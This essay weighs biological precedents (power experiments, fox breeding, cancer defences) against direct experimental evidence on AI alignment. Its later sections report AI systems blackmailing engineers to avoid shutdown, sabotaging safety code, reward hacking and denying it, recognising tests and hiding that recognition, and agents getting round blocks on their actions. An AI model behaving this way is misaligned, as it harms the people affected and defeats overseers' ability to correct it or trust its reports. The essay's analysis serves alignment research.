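In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned male students to play guards or prisoners in a basement at Stanford University, and stopped the study after six days because the guards were cruel. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier used the study's archives to show that the staff had told the guards how to behave, so the study was partly a test of obedience. When Stephen Reicher and Alex Haslam ran a prison study with 15 men for the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

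A subtler experiment also provides only weak evidence. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to recall either having power over someone or someone having power over them, and then to draw an E on their own foreheads. Of those who recalled having power, 33% drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of the others. The Many Labs 3 project later repeated one of the experiments from the same paper with 2,696 students and 737 people online, and found no effect. However, remembering power is a weak substitute for having it, so this failure is little evidence about how power affects dictators.

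Experiments with real money are more convincing. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Christoph Engel's 2011 analysis of more than 100 such studies found that players gave away 28% on average. About 36% of them gave nothing, and about 17% split the money equally. These figures may overstate people's generosity, since the players know that a researcher is watching. In 2013 Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer had an actor hand casino chips to people at bus stops in Las Vegas, with a stranger standing nearby. None of the people who were unaware of the experiment shared any chips with the stranger.

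In a 2015 experiment with 478 people, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues directly varied how much power leaders had. Leaders divided money between themselves and their followers, and could take more for themselves by reducing the group's total. Those with more followers or more options did this more often. In a further experiment with 240 people, those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

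All of these stakes were small, and keeping a windfall is hardly cruel. The results still count against using the low rate of psychopathy to estimate how many people would misuse great power, because many people who are decent to their neighbours give a stranger nothing when they don't have to.

### Foxes that breeders selected for tameness

Animal breeding is closer to engineering than upbringing is, because a breeder chooses which traits to select for. In the best-known experiment, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia in 1959. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with Belyaev and later led it, reported the results in 1999.

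From when a pup was about a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand once a month while trying to stroke it. The staff graded the foxes for tameness at seven or eight months. Foxes in the lowest grade fled or bit, those in the middle grade put up with handling, and those in the highest wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation the staff had to add an "elite" grade above these for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. The staff bred only the tamest foxes, usually no more than 5% of males and about 20% of females. They didn't train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change would come from genes.

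| Generation | Share of pups in the elite grade |
|---|---|
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th to 35th (about 1999) | 70 to 80% |

After forty years and about 45,000 foxes, with very strict selection for tameness, a single and easily observed trait, 20% to 30% of the animals still fell short of the top grade. Most of those were fairly tame and didn't bite people. To check that the tameness was genetic, the researchers bred a second line for aggression and moved embryos between mothers from the two lines. The pups mostly behaved like their genetic parents.

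In December 2019 Kathryn Lord, Elinor Karlsson and colleagues published a critique of how people tell this story. The founding foxes came from stock that farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had begun breeding in the late nineteenth century, and photographs from the 1920s already show friendly farm foxes there with white patches on their fur. The critique mainly disputes the claim that selecting for tameness also produces spots and floppy ears. It doesn't overturn the rise in tameness after 1959, but it weakens the idea that breeders turned a wild animal into a friendly one within a few decades, because the foxes' ancestors had already spent decades on farms, where the most frightened and aggressive animals may have left fewer young.

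The choice of species also makes breeding look more reliable than it is. People have domesticated only a tiny minority of the animal species they have encountered, and failed attempts to breed tame animals get little popular coverage.

### Christiano's comparison with breeding

Paul Christiano thinks breeding is a better model of AI training than natural selection is. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he says the most important difference between AI training and natural selection is that developers can deliberately shape training. He imagines people breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), and thinks the humans they bred would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of behaviour we see in people today. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks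 it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

The obvious objection is that breeders have never selected animals smarter than themselves. A fox can't work out that the person feeding it decides which foxes will breed. If it could, a fox that hated people would have a good reason to act friendly. Christiano accepts much of this objection. In the same essay, he agrees with Yudkowsky that, above some level of ability, AI systems with a very wide range of motives would behave well in training to preserve their influence.

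His answer is that the smartest friendly humans run the programme, so the breeders improve along with the population and never have to judge anyone vastly cleverer than themselves. He also argues that developers can keep training an AI as its abilities gradually grow, so current methods don't require one enormous leap. The AI equivalent would be to have trusted models help check slightly stronger ones. This could work well if the early models really are trustworthy, but if they aren't and nobody notices, untrustworthy models will be choosing their successors.

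Breeding can also unexpectedly change traits that breeders aren't watching. Breeding pugs for flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Breeders can at least see that problem, while AI developers may not know which of a model's traits to check. And a dog that is gentle at home has never had control over the people it lives with, so nobody knows what its gentleness would lead to if it did.

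The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* defends the comparison and addresses that last difficulty. Dogs respond to human faces with a rise in oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, and have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves. But superintelligent dogs might replace us with ideal owners who loved and played with them more than any human could. The essay is still optimistic, because gradient descent is more precise than breeding, and because a language model can describe in detail what people want from a companion, while a dog's genes can't contain that idea. Developers also have an advantage over parents, since human brains sometimes find cruelty rewarding and developers can choose not to reward it in a model.

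These are good reasons to expect more control than a fox breeder has, but a subject that can recognise the test is still a problem.

Dog bites are one measure of how reliable breeding is, even after thousands of years. In a survey covering 2001 to 2003, Julie Gilchrist and colleagues estimated that dogs bit about 4.5 million Americans a year, nearly a fifth of whom needed medical attention. The country had a little over 60 million dogs, so there were about seven bites per 100 dogs each year. Owners accept this because the harm one dog can do is limited.

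### How bodies control selfish cells

The most reliable cooperation in nature is between the cells of an animal's body. A human body has around 30 trillion cells, and nearly all of them divide only when they should, do a specialised job and die when the body no longer needs them. They do this even though any cell that escaped these limits could leave more descendants than its neighbours, at least until the body died.

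The cells in a body cooperate mainly because they all descend from one fertilised egg and carry almost the same genes. A skin cell's genes can reach the next generation only through the eggs or sperm of the body it belongs to. Mutations can still produce a cell that multiplies at the body's expense, so bodies have several layers of defence. Proteins repair damaged DNA. If the damage is too great, a protein called p53 can stop the cell from dividing or make it kill itself. Chromosomes have protective ends that wear down with each division, which limits how many times most cells can divide. Immune cells attack many of the abnormal cells that remain.

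Cancer is what happens when a line of cells gets past all of this. The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimates that about one person in five develops it during their lifetime, and that one man in nine and one woman in twelve die of it. If each of 30 trillion cells had the same independent chance $p$ of starting a cancer, then

$$1-(1-p)^{3\times10^{13}} = 0.2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 7\times10^{-15}$$

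That is about one cell in 130 trillion, an extremely low failure rate per cell, but it still gives a person a one-in-five chance of a dangerous disease.

Smaller failures are common. In 2018, Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues examined healthy gullet tissue from nine people and found that 2% to 37% of cells in the middle-aged and older donors had mutations in TP53, the gene for p53. Most patches of these mutant cells never become cancer, because a cell usually has to escape several controls. Tumours also adapt to treatment. A drug that kills most of a tumour selects for resistant cells, which survive and multiply.

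Evolution can improve these defences in species that would otherwise face a higher risk of cancer. Lisa Abegglen and colleagues estimated in 2015, from the records of 644 elephant deaths, that about 5% of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11% to 25% of people. An elephant has far more cells than a person and lives for decades, so without better defences one might expect nearly every elephant to get cancer. Elephants have about 20 copies of the gene TP53, where people have one from each parent, and their damaged cells kill themselves more readily. Orsolya Vincze and colleagues later examined records of 110,148 zoo mammals from 191 species and found that larger species were no more likely to die of cancer than smaller ones.

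Human defences against cancer work best in youth. About half of American cancer patients are over 65 at diagnosis. Our ancestors had finished having children by that age, so natural selection had little effect on health after it. The body is more reliable under the conditions in which selection shaped it than outside them.

AI developers could borrow the body's general idea of several independent barriers, including limits on copying and a way to shut a system down from outside. But cells cooperate mainly because they have a common genetic interest, which developers can't reproduce between AIs and people. Copies of one AI might cooperate with one another for a similar reason, but that reason doesn't extend to people.

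### Miller's proposal about genes and brains

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who criticised Turner and Pope's account of human values, proposes that alignment researchers study how evolution has kept animals' brains aligned with their genes for about 540 million years. He compares genes to people and brains to the superintelligent systems people might build. Genes are extremely simple compared with the brains they build, and they can't see, plan or react within an animal's lifetime. Yet most animals' brains do a decent job of keeping the animal alive and passing on its genes.

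He illustrates the difficulty with a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman. Each simulated creature had one network that chose actions and changed with learning, and another, fixed by its genes, that judged whether its situation was good or bad. A creature born with a network that judged predators to be good would learn to run towards them with increasing skill. Only creatures with sensible judgements survived to pass them on.

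Miller recommends dividing alignment into separate problems, because evolution gave animals many separate motives, such as finding food and mates, avoiding danger and caring for offspring. He doubts that any single master objective would have worked as well. Keeping an AI safe from hackers, for example, might have something in common with how an immune system works, while getting AI systems to share electricity and computing power might resemble food-sharing among primates.

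He also sees a warning in how evolution reached this point, through quadrillions of animals that learned the wrong things and died. They are weaker evidence of difficulty than they seem, because evolution solves every problem by trial and error, and we would expect about as many deaths whether or not an engineer would find the problem easy. The success of living species is also partly a selection effect, since species whose brains served their genes badly are mostly extinct.

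Miller's comparison does bear on the objection to Christiano, because natural selection has no intelligence and still shaped intelligent minds. It could do so because it selected on whether animals actually left descendants, which they could not fake, whereas a clever enough subject can fake the behaviour a breeder tests for. Developers could select on real outcomes too, but for the failures that worry them most, they would have to let the disaster happen first. Selecting on real outcomes also gives no guarantee once conditions change, since natural selection produced people who use contraception.

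### One failure among many agents

A low failure rate per individual can still make some failure almost certain in a large group. If each of $n$ agents fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Failure rate per agent | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (psychopathy, all studies) | 37% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
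| 1.2% (psychopathy, clinical checklist) | 11% | 70% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |

At the checklist rate, a group of 58 people is more likely than not to contain a psychopath. So a plan that fails if even one of a thousand agents turns out badly needs a much higher success rate than the human one.

Human societies survive having some psychopaths because most people around them are not psychopaths, and those people have locks, contracts, gossip and courts. *Alignment is social*, the abstract of a 2025 talk, argues that societies get cooperation through formal and informal institutions, not by giving everyone the same innate preferences. These institutions sort behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, and people adjust to that. Voudouris and colleagues make the related point that norms and institutions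 make it tolerably safe to delegate work to other people, but still don't constrain AI systems. Some of the cooperation that seems to come from upbringing therefore comes from the people, norms and institutions that surround adults afterwards.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is roughly true of strangers but quite wrong for copies of one AI. Copies have the same weights and therefore the same flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three groups of 1,000 agents, and that the average agent in each has a 1% chance of failing. In the mixed case, the shared weights have a 10% chance of containing a flaw, and if they do, each copy has a 10% chance of meeting a situation that triggers it.

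| | Independent agents | Copies that all fail or all succeed | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 99.996% | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of 50 or more failures | Practically 0 | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically 0 | 1% | Practically 0 |

Using copies of one agent instead of independent agents makes it less likely that any agent fails, but much more likely that many fail at once. Which is safer depends on how many failures people can survive. A hospital that can cope with ten bad agents but not a hundred is safer with independent agents. If a single failure would be fatal, copies are safer.

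Li-Fraumeni syndrome is a real example of a shared flaw. People with the syndrome are born with one broken copy of TP53 in every cell. Phuong Mai and colleagues found in 2016 that nearly all carriers of these mutations developed cancer by the age of 70. Carriers have as many cells and layers of defence as anyone else, but the same layer is damaged in every cell.

For the same reason, having copies of a model check one another's work adds less safety than using the same number of independent checkers. If a model tends to hide mistakes, its copies may too. Developers can reduce this risk by using checkers with different training, though models that learned from similar text may still miss the same problems.

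Copies of a model have a large advantage over people in that testing one gives information about all of them, and one repair can fix them all. But establishing a very low failure rate takes a lot of testing. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without failing, the developers can be about 95% confident only that its failure rate is below $3/n$. After a million tests without a failure, the rate could still be three in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model can't tell the two apart.

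## What trained AI systems show, and how much weight that leaves to biology

Failure rates among people, foxes and cells matter less if researchers can measure AI models directly. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that they now can, and that this makes the comparison with evolution obsolete. It gives the example that most wars have fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable first guess for the next war. But reports from the Russo-Ukrainian war are much better evidence of its toll, so it would be absurd to conclude from past wars that it has had fewer than a million casualties. Likewise, evolution may have been a fair guide to AI in 2005, but researchers can now train a model, put it in a situation unlike its training and see what it does. Even poor evidence of this kind is much better than a broad analogy, according to the essay.

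### When one piece of evidence makes another redundant

Let $D$ be the direct evidence and $E$ the biological precedent. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis $H$ twice:

$$\frac{P(H\mid D,E)}{P(\neg H\mid D,E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid D,H)}{P(E\mid D,\neg H)}$$

The last ratio measures how much the precedent adds for someone who already has the direct evidence. If it equals 1, the precedent is redundant. For example, a car in the drive is evidence that a neighbour is at home, but it adds nothing for someone who is already talking to the neighbour on the doorstep.

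We no longer need examples from human evolution, such as contraception, to know that AI training *can* miss its target. OpenAI gives the example of an image classifier that learned to recognise the hospital that took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease, yet looked correct on data like its training data.

The war example is slightly different, because past wars still carry a little information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that past wars suggest 10,000 casualties, give or take 1.5 orders of magnitude, while reports from the war itself suggest a million, give or take 0.15. If both errors follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate weights each figure by its precision:

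$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/s_1^2 + x_2/s_2^2}{1/s_1^2 + 1/s_2^2}$$

Here each $x$ is the logarithm of an estimate (4 for 10,000 and 6 for a million) and each $s$ is its uncertainty in orders of magnitude. The result is about 955,000, so past wars barely change the estimate. But if the reports could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, the combined estimate drops to about 240,000. Direct evidence overwhelms a broad average only when it is much more precise, so the essay dismisses the question of quality too quickly.

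Experiments on the models of 2026 are direct evidence about those models, but they are evidence from an earlier case when used to predict a superintelligence, so they need their own relevance $r$.

$r$ can be well below 1 even between one generation of AI and the next. According to the essay, it seemed very likely in 2015 that any AI capable of intelligent behaviour would have obvious goals, as clever animals do. Chatbots then held intelligent conversations with little sign of goals. The agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks on computers, again look more like animals in this respect. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how the developers of the Qwen models blocked their agents from certain actions on a code-sharing site, and the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

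### What each biological picture predicts

If AI training resembles learning within a lifetime, a model's motives should track what training rewarded, and its good behaviour should carry over to new situations. If training resembles evolution, the model's motives should match the developers' wishes in training but diverge from them elsewhere. Under either analogy, a model should behave well in cases close to its training data, so only experiments that change the situation can show which analogy is right. Fine control over parameters doesn't settle the question, because pessimists think it also gives a model room to imitate friendliness.

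MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaves in other ways. They took a model that had only learned to continue text, taught it ways to cheat through either specially written documents or instructions, and then trained it with rewards on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. As expected, the model learned to cheat, for example by making a test pass when the program didn't work. It also began to fake agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious people and reason about harmful goals, none of which the tasks called for. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training in one narrow kind of misconduct produces many kinds.

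The main result is consistent with both pessimistic and optimistic views of alignment. Pessimists can point out that the developers wanted working programs but got a model that engaged in sabotage, while optimists can answer that the model learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating.

In a more informative variation on the experiment, the instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated, but most of the other misconduct didn't appear. Similarly, a child who learns to bluff at cards doesn't usually become a liar, because everyone treats bluffing as part of the game. Belyaev's fox breeders, by contrast, couldn't tell a fox what a test meant. The result favours the lifetime comparison as a guide to how training works, but it is no reason for optimism about what developers will reward.

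### Training that carried over and training that did not

*Teaching Claude Why* (2026), a study led by Kutasov and Jermyn of Anthropic, has a result for each side. In earlier tests, Claude models had blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers compared ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. They measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of fictional scenario, where it could achieve a goal through blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing somebody for a crime. Amounts of training data below are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

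| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI doesn't misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of an AI resisting nearly the same temptation made surprisingly little difference. Examples that also explained why the AI resisted worked far better. Examples of the model giving advice worked just as well with 1/28 as much text, even though the user, not the model, faces the dilemma in them. The quality of the advice examples mattered a great deal. In the last stage of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should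 behave. Without that stage, the rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit, in which the model trained on advice misbehaved least by the overall measure. Training on scenarios like the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misconduct in audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than its successors in situations far from its training.

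Training on advice generalized, as the lifetime picture predicts, while training on near-copies of the test didn't, as the evolution picture predicts. Both used gradient descent on the same kind of network, so the difference came from the examples and can't depend on whether gradient descent is more like natural selection or more like a childhood. Even if children also learn more from reasons than from drill, as an optimist might plausibly say, nobody could have predicted from this that 3 million tokens of advice would match 85 million tokens of practice.

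The study's explanation of the blackmail has even less to do with biology. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in science fiction would, because its safety training had covered chats but not this kind of work. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, whereas being called by a different name doesn't make a person more likely to blackmail someone. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail.

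Training on three million tokens of ethical dilemmas may have produced the advice result just by making the model better at recognising ethics tests. The audit makes this less likely, but a model might recognise an audit too. Kutasov and colleagues also don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

### How often good training generalises

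Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, gave a less encouraging assessment. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more hopeful evidence. In the study, AI agents invented training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the scores and tried again. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The best methods outperformed those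 from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

The two accounts are compatible, because Lindsey describes what often happens, while Chen and colleagues report the best of many attempts. Researchers already knew how to measure the ten failures, as the title of Chen and colleagues' paper indicates. For such failures, the evidence counts against the pessimists' strongest claim, that training almost always misses its target. It counts equally against any hope that good behaviour will spread from one kind of training to everything else. It doesn't bear directly on failures that nobody has thought to measure.

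### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Agents often find a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job, which developers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

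OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Three Google models cheated in 8.0%, 18.6% and 62.8% of runs, with Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest. Developers train all these models by gradient descent and reward, so a resemblance between training and evolution can't explain the nearly eightyfold difference between Astra and Flash. That difference comes from something the companies do differently, and natural selection and childhood offer little evidence about what it is.

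Cheating also supports the analogy with evolution less than it may seem to, because evolution mainly warns of goal misgeneralisation, while an agent that cheats has often learned exactly what a faulty measure rewarded, which is goal misspecification. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models and found cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason mostly through rewards for correct results. DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated much more than DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model with less of that training. Pessimists would expect this difference because training keeps whatever gets results, and optimists would expect it because models learn what developers reward.

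Models' behavior after cheating is a bit more revealing. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, and that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. A model that denies cheating may accurately represent the aim it is defeating, as people do when they use contraception. That fits the comparison with evolution better than a simple misunderstanding would. But a model may also deny cheating because training rewarded confident reports of success, in which case the denial is another behavior learned from a faulty measure.

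A single cheating rate can't describe a model's character, because some tasks make cheating much easier or more tempting than others. MIRI cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. An earlier Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, had a cheating rate of 0% on *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, but both the model and the tasks were different.

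### Results that fit either picture

A perfect score on an alignment test is often among the least informative results. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed 0% misconduct in Anthropic's tests, which at first made alignment seem solved, but the model had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. The scenarios Anthropic trained it on may have taught it what a test looks like.

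Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with good motives has a 98% chance of a perfect score, and a model that behaves well only in tests has a 93% chance. A perfect score then has a likelihood ratio of 1.05, which raises a 50% estimate that the model has good motives to 51%.

Models don't always say when they suspect a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to turn its internal activity into ordinary sentences and another to reconstruct the activity from those sentences alone, so the sentences had to contain real information. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less useful, because newer models do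 more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey gives this as one reason the team changed its priorities.

Failures in tests can be ambiguous too, if the model responds as though it were continuing a story. Some of these failures aren't unkind. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. A model that coaches a whistleblower may be acting out of something like concern for the public, yet not doing what its developers intended. Such cases complicate the use of human kindness as a precedent for alignment.

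Misconduct outside tests is better evidence, and some has occurred. Lindsey mentions AI systems that attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. After investigating such incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without breaking the rules.

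### Whether the pessimists' theory can be tested

Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendliness that developers have trained into a model, and they also think the most important distribution shift is still to come. Until then, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, but afterwards it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before the shift, but the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try" (quoted by Barnett and colleagues).

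Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable. They accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they want the theory to make predictions about earlier systems. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee that language models would be so easy to make friendly, and have since declared every new result compatible with their original view. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training didn't cover, often giving it new tools, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

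The absence of such plots is weak evidence, because an AI with no chance of succeeding would gain nothing by trying. But if Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes the same predictions as its rivals until it's too late, the behavior of today's models can't be evidence for it either. Yet they cite that behavior as support, listing blackmail, cheating, flattery and other misconduct as things their theory predicts. If they raise their estimate of alignment difficulty when models resort to blackmail, they have to lower it when models don't.

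How much an improvement in a model's behavior should lower estimates of alignment difficulty depends on what the developers did between tests. The blackmail appeared before Anthropic had trained against it. Both sides would expect it to disappear once the company had trained Claude on scenarios much like the test, so that improvement is almost no evidence for either view. The model trained on advice, however, improved in situations unlike its training. The pessimists' theory gives no particular reason to expect that, so Yudkowsky and Soares should count it at least slightly against their view. The charge that their view is unfalsifiable is therefore only partly right. Nobody can test in advance what happens after an AI becomes too powerful to correct, but researchers are already testing whether motives diverge when the situation changes.

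Barnett and colleagues also doubt that there will be a sharp divide between AI that people can switch off and AI that could take over the world. They point out that Microsoft can't be switched off like a tool, but can't take over the world either. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, where people could correct problems, as OpenAI did from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about enslaved dragons, which will roast their masters once they mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed of their growth matters.

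Slow growth would help if serious failures appeared in the middle range and people could fix them. Anthropic's incidents are evidence for both sides. The audits missed a severe problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but the company survived to find it and change its training, as Barnett and colleagues would expect.

Evan Hubinger, whose 2019 paper supplied much of the vocabulary of the evolution argument and who now works at Anthropic, is fairly happy with today's models but remains very worried about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025), he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would find it a close call to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would want on full reflection, and would probably pick Claude.

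### Whether biology says more about the gap

Human history contains one very wide gap of this kind, between ancestors who had little control over their surroundings and descendants who have a great deal. Even if we set aside the objection that selection favours heritable traits and not DNA, the human case shows only that a long record of good results can end when new options appear. Anthropic's incidents support the same point on a much smaller scale, but in systems closer to the ones in question. Evolution also involves no inspection or retraining, so the human case can't show how much either would help.

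AI experiments cross much smaller gaps, but researchers can repeat them and count the results. If a fix has the same chance of surviving each 4.7-fold increase in a model's size, the largest that Chen and colleagues tried, it would have to survive about six increases to keep working in a model 10,000 times as large. With a 95% chance at each step, it would survive all six 74% of the time, but with an 80% chance it would do so only 26% of the time. This calculation is crude, since size isn't the same as power, developers can repair a fix that fails along the way, and Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the last step is unlike the others. But researchers could measure the chance of surviving each step, whereas all we can infer from contraception is that it is below 100%.

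Perhaps the most useful biological evidence on the gap comes from the experiments in which leaders with more power took more for themselves. But those leaders were people, with human rewards and a lifetime among equals. Developers can run a similar experiment on a model by widening its authority one step at a time. The results would be more informative than the human ones, as long as the model couldn't tell that the authority wasn't real.
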